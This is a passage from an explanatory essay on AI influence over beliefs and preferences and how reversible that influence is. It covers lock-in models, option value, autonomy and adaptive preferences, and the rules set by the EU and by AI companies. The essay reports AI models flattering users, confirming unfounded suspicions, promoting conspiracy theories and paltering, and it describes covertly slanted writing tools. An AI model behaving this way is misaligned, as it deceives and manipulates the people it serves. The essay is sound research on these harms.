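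Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. In small grid worlds, this baseline combined with relative reachability avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. Predicting how a person's tastes will change is much harder than predicting what will happen to a vase on a conveyor belt.

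### Feedback between models and populations

In the models so far, the AI changes people one at a time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models an AI that also learns from the people it influences. One AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user combines her own noisy observations with the AI's estimate, which the AI builds from everyone's current beliefs. She treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts her opinion twice and becomes overconfident. The AI then learns her inflated confidence and passes it on.

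Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A belief that goes from the users to the AI and back has its weight multiplied by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, old opinions lose their influence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence accumulates, and the group settles on a wrong answer with great confidence. At 0.9, fifty round trips shrink an old opinion's influence to 0.5% of its original size, while at 1.1 they multiply it by 117. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross the threshold.

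That threshold is low, but the weights probably shrink as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI gives each of 100 users a hundredth of the weight it gives itself, the formula reduces to λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, and in their model no amount of new evidence reverses it while the feedback loop between users and the AI continues. But if everyone stopped listening to the AI, their beliefs would immediately return to the accurate ones supported by their own observations, which the model records separately. Real people rarely remember which of their opinions they held before they asked a chatbot, so they would probably recover more slowly, if at all.

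The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model playing people who consulted an "authority" about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The authority was the same model, summarising the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

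The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in a year of messages from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT models. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version. When they followed heavy users individually, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two. Even a clear fall would show only that people were typing about a narrower range of things, not that a population was stuck with a false belief.

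### Which numbers come from people

Most of the parameters in these models are assumptions. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper assumes that the reward functions and how they change are known, and Qiu and colleagues did not measure either kind of trust. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to get rules for how preferences change: borrow them from existing models of opinion, or learn them from data. Borrowing is easier, but the borrowed rules can determine in advance whether a change can be permanent. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, everyone has an innate opinion that always influences them, and people click less once a feed has pushed them too far from it, so the model rules out irreversible change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds on well-known effects, such as people's tendency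 to like what they see often, but leaves estimating the models from real behaviour to future work.

The chance that one exposure changes someone's tastes is still largely unmeasured. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice daily for five days, with or without personalisation. Several of the changes they saw in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. This suggests modellers should pay at least as much attention to repetition as to personalisation, but five days of use can't show how quickly such changes would reverse.

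Return rates are better known, though mostly for things other than tastes. Allcott and colleagues used data from real phones to estimate how much of an app habit carries over from one three-week period to the next. The experiment on X's feed is the closest counterpart to a small return chance. If the algorithm had originally shifted long-term users' politics as much as it shifted new users', that shift faded by at most about 4% a week after the algorithm was switched off. A single return chance can't describe AI persuasion, whose effects seem to fade quickly at first and slowly later.

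Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2024), in *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, followed 194 people for 91 days as they tried to weaken a habit of smoking, drinking, snacking or sitting. The decline typically slowed over time and levelled off after 1 to 65 days. Earlier studies estimated that forming a habit takes between a few days and almost a year, though the longest estimates are extrapolations. These ranges don't support the two-state example's assumption that a change takes longer to reverse than to make. But the participants wanted to change and had a plan for it, which is rarely true of people whose feed has changed their tastes without their noticing.

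A plan for breaking a habit may matter less than one would expect. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026) reports a 13-week randomised trial with 313 people. Strategies such as replacing the snack or keeping it out of the house made the habit weaken faster in the first week, but there was no evidence that any one strategy had weakened it more than another by the end.

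Nobody has yet measured both how fast an AI-induced preference forms and how fast it reverses in the same people. A trial that turned X's algorithmic feed on and then off for each participant could measure both rates if it surveyed them every week, but no such trial has been run.

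## Why irreversibility might justify stricter limits

Nobody knows how quickly most AI-induced changes of taste or opinion reverse, so people have to set limits on AI influence without that knowledge. Some economists argue that people should be slower to do something permanent while they are still learning about its effects. Some philosophers argue that a person's approval of a change counts for little if she gives it after the change, or that certain kinds of influence violate her autonomy. Each of these arguments might justify stricter limits, but on different changes.

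Three invented cases illustrate the differences. A chatbot uses accurate evidence to talk Tom out of believing that the moon landings were staged, and years later he still accepts that they happened. A video app shows Maria more and more true crime until she no longer enjoys the nature films she used to watch. Sam writes an essay with a tool that its maker has secretly slanted against rent control, and he comes to oppose rent control.

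### What waiting is worth

The economic argument began with decisions about forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide on an irreversible development whose costs are not yet known. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their example as a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

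Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows yet whether a change in people would be good or bad.
2. People will know more later.
3. Nobody can cheaply undo the change if it turns out badly.
4. Anyone who waits can still make the change later.

If all four conditions hold, waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Comparing average outcomes leaves this value out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility create option value only if there is also a chance to learn.

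Suppose a company is considering a chatbot feature that would permanently change what its users want. The change has a 70% chance of being worth +20 to each user and a 30% chance of being worth −40. The company can find out which by waiting a year, but the delay would reduce the value of a good change from +20 to +15.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value per user |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 | 2 |
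| Wait, then release only if the change is good | 0.7 × 15 | 10.5 |
| Release now, if a bad change can be undone for a total loss of 5 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 | 12.5 |

Releasing the feature now seems worthwhile because its value is 2, compared with 0 for doing nothing, but waiting is worth over five times as much. If the company could undo a bad change and limit the total loss to 5, releasing now would be the best choice. The chances and benefits are the same in both cases, so whether the company should wait depends only on whether the change is reversible.

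Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure option value as the value of waiting with the prospect of learning minus the value of waiting without it. If the company waited and learned nothing, releasing the feature a year later would be worth −1.5 points on average, so it would never release the feature and would get 0. Waiting with the prospect of learning is worth 10.5 points, so the option value is also 10.5. A company that forgets it may learn something compares the 2 points it expects from releasing now with 0, and releases the feature. If it subtracts the option value from those 2 points, it gets −8.5 and waits.

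Waiting isn't always better. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. In the example, releasing now is better if the chance of a good change is above 89%, or if delaying would lose more than about 17 of the 20 points.

The example also shows how well a correction must work to justify releasing first and correcting later. The company should release now only if a bad change would make each user lose less than 11.7 points in total. If the loss is proportional to the share of the change that remains after correction, and correcting people adds no loss of its own, that share has to be below 29%. With these invented stakes, debunking the article on trickle-down economics would not be enough by itself, because it left 57% of the article's effect, but adding the earlier warning reduced that to 24%.

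Option value is a weak reason to delay Tom's conversation, even though his new belief may be permanent, because that belief is very likely to be true. Historians and engineers can check the chatbot's evidence before he sees it, so the chance that the change is good might be 95%. With the same stakes, talking to him now is worth 17 points and waiting is worth 14.25.

### When the only way to learn is to try

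The example assumes that the company can find out whether the change is good without exposing anyone to it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Botanists, for instance, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. Learning is dependent when only the development itself provides the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed.

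If the chatbot company could learn only by releasing the feature to everyone, it would learn nothing by waiting a year. Waiting would then be worth 0 and releasing would be worth 2, so there would be no case for waiting. Learning about AI influence often depends on people being exposed to it, since most of the evidence comes from experiments that expose them and from people who already use AI.

A small trial can solve much of this problem. Suppose the company releases the feature to 1% of its users for a year, and this shows whether the change is good. The average value per user is then 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 10.5, or 10.4, close to the 10.5 it would be if the company could learn without exposing anyone. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argue that if developing a small part of an area of land provides most of the information, a little development may be better than either none or a lot.

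The average doesn't show that the risk falls on the people in the trial. There is a 30% chance that all of them permanently lose 40 points to spare the other 99% of users that loss. They should at least know this and agree to it. Small trials also can't reveal every kind of effect. For example, when words typical of ChatGPT spread from one speaker to another, the change may be visible only after a large part of the population has been exposed.

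Tastes are especially hard to learn about in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way. One of her examples, retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is eating durian, a fruit with a notorious smell. People who haven't tried it can't tell from descriptions whether they would like it. Similarly, Maria can't fully know what it would be like to love true crime until she does.

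People may be able to predict more than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes research suggesting that people judge unfamiliar things by similar ones they know. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can make a reasonable guess from red and green ones, and Maria could probably make a similar guess from crime novels. But to the extent that she has to try the videos to find out, being able to go back is more useful to her than a delay, because she can try them, decide and stop.

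### When delay is permanent too

Sunstein uses option value to support what he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He argues that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible loss would be, they should be willing to pay extra to keep the ability to prevent it. How much extra depends on the details of the case.

He doesn't think irreversibility is enough by itself to justify stricter limits. The change also has to be for the worse and fairly large. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Maria's new taste in videos might also be permanent without justifying any expensive precautions, unless it comes with something worse, such as a lasting fear of leaving the house.

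The main objection is that caution can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein points out that a country trying to prevent climate change may come to depend more on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. Similarly, regulators might stop chatbots from discussing vaccines, to protect people from lasting false beliefs. If a man who would have accepted a vaccine after talking to a chatbot dies of the disease instead, that harm is as permanent as any the limit was meant to prevent.

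A precautionary principle therefore requires comparing the likely losses on each side rather than simply favouring inaction. Sunstein does this for climate change and concludes that the irreversible harm from warming justifies the irreversible expense of cutting emissions. Nobody can yet make that comparison with much confidence for most kinds of AI influence.

A permanent ban would also stop people from learning whether the banned system was harmful, whereas a temporary one would let them reconsider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar argument about life sentences without parole. She argues that prisoners may change profoundly, but these sentences leave no way to take that into account.

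Sunstein also describes a different reason to care about irreversible losses. People who mourn an extinct species think that something unique has gone and that no amount of money would be equivalent to it. People might feel the same way if AI made a whole population think alike, even if everyone became slightly better informed. This is a reason not to measure every loss on a single scale, but Sunstein says it doesn't favour any particular policy.

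Option value doesn't explain what is wrong with Sam's writing tool. Suppose rent control does make housing scarcer, and the company that makes the tool has excellent evidence for this. The change in Sam's opinion would probably be an improvement, and the company would have no reason to wait. Many people would still object to the secret slant, for reasons other than its expected outcome.

The calculation also assumes that +20 and −40 mean the same thing before and after the change. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about what people will want in future can be a powerful reason to conserve nature. But the maker of a persuasive AI can influence what people will want, while a forest's owners can only guess. If a feature makes its users want whatever it offers, they may score it +20 for that reason alone.

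### Approval from the person who changed

The philosopher Jon Elster raised this problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. His book *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

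Elster calls these adaptive preferences. If people's preferences adapted fully to any policy, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would not help in choosing between policies. Elster considers this a serious problem for utilitarianism. Maria may be a bit like the fox. If the app stopped showing her good nature films and she then decided that nature films are dull, her satisfaction with her feed is poor evidence that it serves her well.

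The same problem affects a popular test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to think. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who prefers a life without children. The government nudges him into adopting a child, whom he comes to love, and he is then glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test even though the government changed what he wanted instead of helping him get it.

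Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't otherwise have known and changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test in its title gives no unique answer for such choices, because people may be happy whichever option they choose. The man in Pettigrew's example might be equally glad of his choice whether he adopts a child or stays childless.

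Sincere approval can even be a bad reason to act. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Deborah has good reason to wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and be glad that she had that child and not another.

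Users' approval of AI can mislead in a similar way. Users tended to like the conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, so a company that relied on their ratings might conclude that those conversations were good for them.

Irreversibility makes this problem worse because if Maria's taste can't change back, she can only judge the change as someone who prefers true crime. If it can, she can eventually compare the two kinds of video after having loved both, although she will still judge by whatever tastes she has at the time. Her approval after an irreversible change therefore isn't enough to justify it. This supports a limit only if the company must justify changing her and has no other good evidence that the change is welcome.

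Tom wanted to know the truth about the moon landings before the conversation and still does, so the chatbot changed his belief but not his aim. Anyone can check whether it served that aim by looking at the evidence about the landings, without relying on Tom's approval.

### Asking before and after

Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after the change is an improvement but still isn't enough. It would rule out the government's nudge, because the man who didn't want children would have refused beforehand. Pettigrew compares this man, whom he calls Happy Parent, with an Unhappy Parent, who wants a child beforehand and still prefers having one afterwards, but finds life much worse in general.

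| Whose values, and when | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood by 128 to 120 beforehand and by 12 to 8 afterwards, so a nudge towards it would pass a test of his preferences at both times. But people who stay child-free keep their original values, so his life would be worth 120 to him if he stayed child-free, with only slight regret about not having children, compared with 12 if he adopted.

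Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may disagree. Whoever chooses now should use a weighted average of what each self would think of the life it is living. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, the results are:

Happy Parent adopts: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free

Unhappy Parent adopts: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free

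Pettigrew would allow a nudge if this kind of average favours it both before and after the nudge. Under this rule, the government may not nudge Unhappy Parent, but it may nudge Happy Parent into adopting, which Pettigrew initially thought seemed wrong. The rule allows this because Happy Parent will be so enthusiastic about being a father that the average favours adoption whenever his future self gets more than about 3% of the weight.

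That is a serious weakness in a test for AI influence. A video app that made Maria mildly fond of true crime might fail, while one that made her obsessed with it could pass because her future self would value the obsession so highly. Pettigrew partly guards against this. He lets a person give no weight to a future self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, and less weight to one she hardly recognises. This could protect someone from becoming a contented extremist, but an obsession with true crime probably isn't morally abhorrent.

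The weights are also hard to find out, and many people have never settled on any. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say about their future selves and at their past choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves too much like strangers, and that it assumes one can meaningfully compare how strongly two such different selves value things.

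Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who studied life's biggest decisions, recommended making them gradually and keeping the option to reverse them, as a couple might by living together before they marry. Gradual change helps only if people notice how they are changing and can still reverse it. Maria's taste changed gradually, but no single video was a big decision, so she never had an occasion to ask whether she wanted to become a different sort of viewer.

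### The method or the permanence

Sam's case seems wrong even if his new opinion is correct and he is pleased with it. A natural explanation is that he didn't form the opinion for himself. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. On this view, people decide for themselves only if they would endorse their values on reflection and that reflection is independent.

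Colburn argues that covert influence destroys this independence. He calls an influence covert if it can explain what someone wants only while it stays hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People in the audience start to want ice cream and think it's because ice cream is delicious. The flashed images are the real explanation, and they can be the whole explanation only as long as people don't know about them.

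On this argument, permanence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to wrong someone by interfering with their autonomy. The cinema interfered with people's autonomy even if their desire for ice cream was gone by the end of the evening. Tom's new belief may last for the rest of his life without any loss of autonomy, because the chatbot could tell him exactly how it was trying to persuade him and its evidence would be just as good.

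It is less clear that Sam's tool is covert in Colburn's sense. Warnings didn't reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, which might suggest that the influence didn't have to be hidden. But people can know about a technique without knowing that it explains their own opinion. Sam could know that his tool is slanted and still believe that he opposes rent control only because of the arguments.

If he learned that he held the opinion only because the tool was slanted, he would have to find other reasons for it or give it up. But the tool has also given him reasons, so he might honestly defend his view without citing the tool, using arguments it selected. To make up his own mind, he would need the arguments it left out.

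The app might tell Maria openly that it recommends true crime because she watches those videos to the end, and she might be happy with that. But if she thinks nature films have got worse, when in fact the app has stopped showing her the good ones, then like the fox she doesn't know the real reason for her taste.

A person's approval of a preference doesn't show that the preference is her own. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been taught to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. Her wish to be obedient may come from the same upbringing, so the fact that it is about her other wishes doesn't make it more truly her own. An AI could likewise teach people both to have certain preferences and to approve of them.

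Losing the ability to revise a view is plausibly also a loss of autonomy, however openly the change came about. But "unable to revise" can mean either that other people have no remedy that changes Tom's mind, or that Tom himself can't respond to good reasons for changing it. Tom could still reconsider if someone produced real evidence that the moon landings were staged, whereas a man who believes that his chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission, and takes every objection as further proof, can't respond to evidence in this way.

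Only the second kind of inability is a loss of autonomy. A belief may survive every attempt to correct it because none of the attempts gave a good reason to abandon it. To test for a loss of autonomy, researchers would need to give people strong new evidence and see whether they respond. There may be no such evidence for a taste, so a better test is whether Maria can still find nature films and give them a fair try.

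Permanence can make a violation of autonomy more serious. Suppose an AI writing tool covertly changes Sam's political opinion while he writes an essay. If his opinion reverts the next day, the tool has interfered with one essay, but if the change lasts for decades, it may affect how he votes in every election, and he may never find out why. So if limits are meant to protect autonomy, they should depend first on the method of influence, and permanence is a reason to make limits on covert methods stricter.

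### Education is irreversible too

Universities aim to change people permanently. In *Transformative Education*, Paul and Quiggin (2021) describe a successful university education as a conceptual revolution in the individual student. Graduates then judge that education by standards it helped form. If hard-to-reverse influence needs strict limits, universities might seem to need them too.

The argument from option value is weaker for schools than for new AI systems, because a girl who doesn't learn to read at seven loses years that she can't get back. Her parents can also find out roughly what schooling does by looking at generations of former pupils, whereas nobody has yet grown old with an AI companion.

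The endorsement problem applies to education too. A graduate's gratitude isn't enough to show that her university changed her for the better, but there is other evidence, such as whether she can now follow arguments she couldn't before. The autonomy argument separates good teaching from bad. A mathematics teacher can tell her class how she is trying to change their minds without making the proof less convincing. A history teacher who secretly leaves out one side of a civil war is doing much the same thing as Sam's writing tool.

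Education shows that permanence alone doesn't make influence wrong, but it doesn't justify every permanent influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that elite universities can give students who had no wish to protect the elite an interest in doing so, and that these students then influence social policy. It also notes that people argue bitterly over parents' control of schooling because early experiences help determine who children become.

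### Undoing influence is also influence

Suppose Sam learns that a slanted AI tool talked him out of supporting rent control. An AI that argued him back into supporting it would be influencing him a second time, and if it did so secretly, it would repeat the original wrong. His approval wouldn't settle whether changing him back was right, because once he had changed back he would approve of that too.

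Sam might have given instructions in advance. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. An AI user could leave a similar instruction, asking a system to argue with them if their politics ever changed. Having asked for this would make it less of an imposition, but by then the user may have changed for good reasons, and their younger self's wishes may feel like a stranger's.

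Some remedies leave more of the decision to Sam than others. The company could remove the slant, tell him what the tool did and show him the arguments it suppressed, without pushing him towards his old opinion. If he thought it over and still opposed rent control, the remaining share of the change would be 100%, but he would have regained much of his independence. So when the concern is autonomy, a remedy can succeed without reversing any of the change.

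No company can avoid influencing people's choices. Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to choose whatever they encountered first, and every cafeteria menu or social media feed has to put something first. But a company can still choose whether to help people get what they already want or to change what they want.

Undoing a change is also harder to justify than preventing it. Before Sam uses the tool, a rule against secret slants doesn't override any opinion he holds. Afterwards, anyone who wants to restore his old view has to work against one he sincerely holds. Prevention can also be an imposition when people have chosen to change. Farbod Akhlaghi, another philosopher, argues for a duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. A limit that stopped a shy man from using an AI tutor to become more outgoing might breach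 that duty, but neither Sam nor Maria asked to be changed.

The option-value calculation should include the moral harm of working against someone's sincere opinion. If this harm raises the total loss from undoing a bad change from 5 points to 15, releasing the feature first would be worth 9.5 points on average. Waiting would be worth 10.5, so it would again be the better choice.

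## Limits that companies and governments could set

Most current rules on AI influence depend on how a system influences people and how much harm it is likely to cause. Some mention whether the harm can be reversed, but none of the main ones requires a company to measure how much a person's changed beliefs or preferences stay changed after someone tries to reverse them.

### What the law says

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation. It covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed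 decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

A company can break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI without meaning to. The European Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes extended the ban to cover manipulation, deception, harm to groups, and unintended harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, but Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they are not binding.

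The guidelines include a harm's duration and reversibility among the factors for judging whether it is significant, but they apply these factors to the harm, not to the change of mind. Sam's writing tool, with its secret slant against rent control, might well count as deceptive. But regulators would also have to show that it led him to a particular decision and that significant harm was likely. If the only effect was that he opposed rent control for the next twenty years, the ban probably wouldn't cover the tool.

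In July 2025, the European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk more serious. It doesn't specify how long developers should track effects on people, or how much of an effect may remain.

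In November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers went a little further and called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI deployments that are risky, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Their advice is not law, and it would be hard to apply to changes in beliefs and preferences, because nobody knows which of those are difficult to reverse until someone has tested them.

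The advisers want to protect human agency, and DG Humana asks whose agency they mean. It describes a hypothetical housing clerk who can change any placement in an AI's ranking of applicants but has only 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds each. She therefore has little practical power to overrule the system. An off switch for a feed algorithm can be just as ineffective if users never notice that the algorithm is changing them.

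Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. A California law in force since January 2026 requires similar reminders for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law specifies what a company owes its users when it changes or withdraws a companion they have grown attached to.

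Reminders that a chatbot is an AI probably do little to prevent attachment or persuasion. Someone who mourns GPT-4o already knows that it is software. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### What AI companies have promised

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold depends on the size of the change and the harm, not on how long the change lasts. A model that could mislead millions of voters for one day might reach it, but a permanent change in people's taste in films would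 not be enough.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms from AI. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its Model Spec now includes human agency among its five main values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model can suggest that a user think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what he would eventually want as a decision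 he has already made.

That affects attempts to undo influence. If ChatGPT predicted that Sam would support rent control again after enough thought, it could show him the arguments he had missed, but it couldn't quietly steer him back. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one overall and reports that its red lines, the uses OpenAI never allows, are unchanged. One already forbade using the models for large-scale manipulation.

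The most detailed definitions of manipulation and deception are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. It defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Deception means trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening, including by misleading them with true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may still write a persuasive essay when a user asks for one, because both know that the essay doesn't express Claude's own view.

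Like Colburn's account of autonomy, these definitions depend on how someone is influenced, not on how long the effect lasts. Anthropic lists reversibility separately, among the factors Claude should weigh when an action might cause harm. Anthropic also advises caution because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make a whole society think more alike.

A model may not behave as its developer says it should. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude sometimes confirmed users' unfounded suspicions, although Anthropic wants it to be honest.

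Another limitation of rules about what users may ask for is that they affect very few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% of conversations broke Anthropic's election rules. Blocking every rule-breaking request would leave nearly 3,000 political conversations unaffected for each one blocked. If a model had a consistent slant, most of its influence would come from those ordinary conversations.

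### Telling an AI to argue truthfully

Costello and colleagues tested a simple limit in a third experiment, with 818 people. GPT-4o again argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about, but this time they instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, between this experiment and their second, which used the same model without that instruction.

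| Instructions to GPT-4o | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Persuade using only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by more than half and had no significant effect on debunking, so on this task, at least, it did little or nothing to weaken useful persuasion. It also made GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories more accurate, as intended. Another AI checked the claims against the web and gave them an average accuracy score of 90 out of 100, up from 77.

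Nearly half of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't do as it was told. In about 15% of cases it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began by supporting the theory and then presented facts that counted against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average rise in the other 85% must therefore have been:

(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 = 8.2 points

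When GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy theory, the truthfulness instruction made it only about a third less persuasive. The paper reports a 67% reduction, but its averages imply that about 67% of the effect remained.

The rest of the effect came from paltering, which means using true facts to mislead. For example, someone arguing that the government sprays chemicals from planes can accurately describe real research on cooling the climate with particles and let the listener connect the two. Fact-checkers can't easily object because no single claim is false. A stronger rule, like Anthropic's, would also forbid selective emphasis, but Costello and colleagues did not test one.

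They present the instruction as a proof of concept. It would not stop a determined manipulator, because a campaign that wants to mislead voters will leave it out. Developers would have to train the limit into the model so that customers couldn't remove it, but OpenAI's training did not stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories.

Such a limit also restricts free expression, because somebody has to decide what counts as accurate. Some conspiracy theories have turned out to be true, and a model that refused to argue for any disputed claim would be less useful to a journalist investigating one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power over public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Requiring truthfulness also doesn't prevent changes of taste, because a companion app can make someone prefer its company to her friends' without telling her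 anything false.

### Slowing the AI down

AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come largely from how much information it provides. To try to reduce that advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They also tested AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to reply.

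| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

Coaching did not significantly change how persuasive the debaters were. The restriction cut the AI's effect by about 30%, which removed its entire advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% range −1.7 to 1.6). But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points.

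The length limit also reduced how much information people received. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. People rated its arguments nearly 12 points lower out of 100, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. This would be a loss to a parent who wants a full answer about a vaccine. A length limit removes true claims along with false ones, and people in these experiments could hardly tell which were which. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

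The restricted AI also seemed 7.5 points more human. A law that slowed chatbots down could therefore work against laws requiring companies to remind people they are talking to a chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. If only length mattered, a campaign could get around a limit on message length by sending more messages. The restricted AI made about two claims per message, so it would need about 20 messages to make as many claims as the unrestricted AI made in six or seven.

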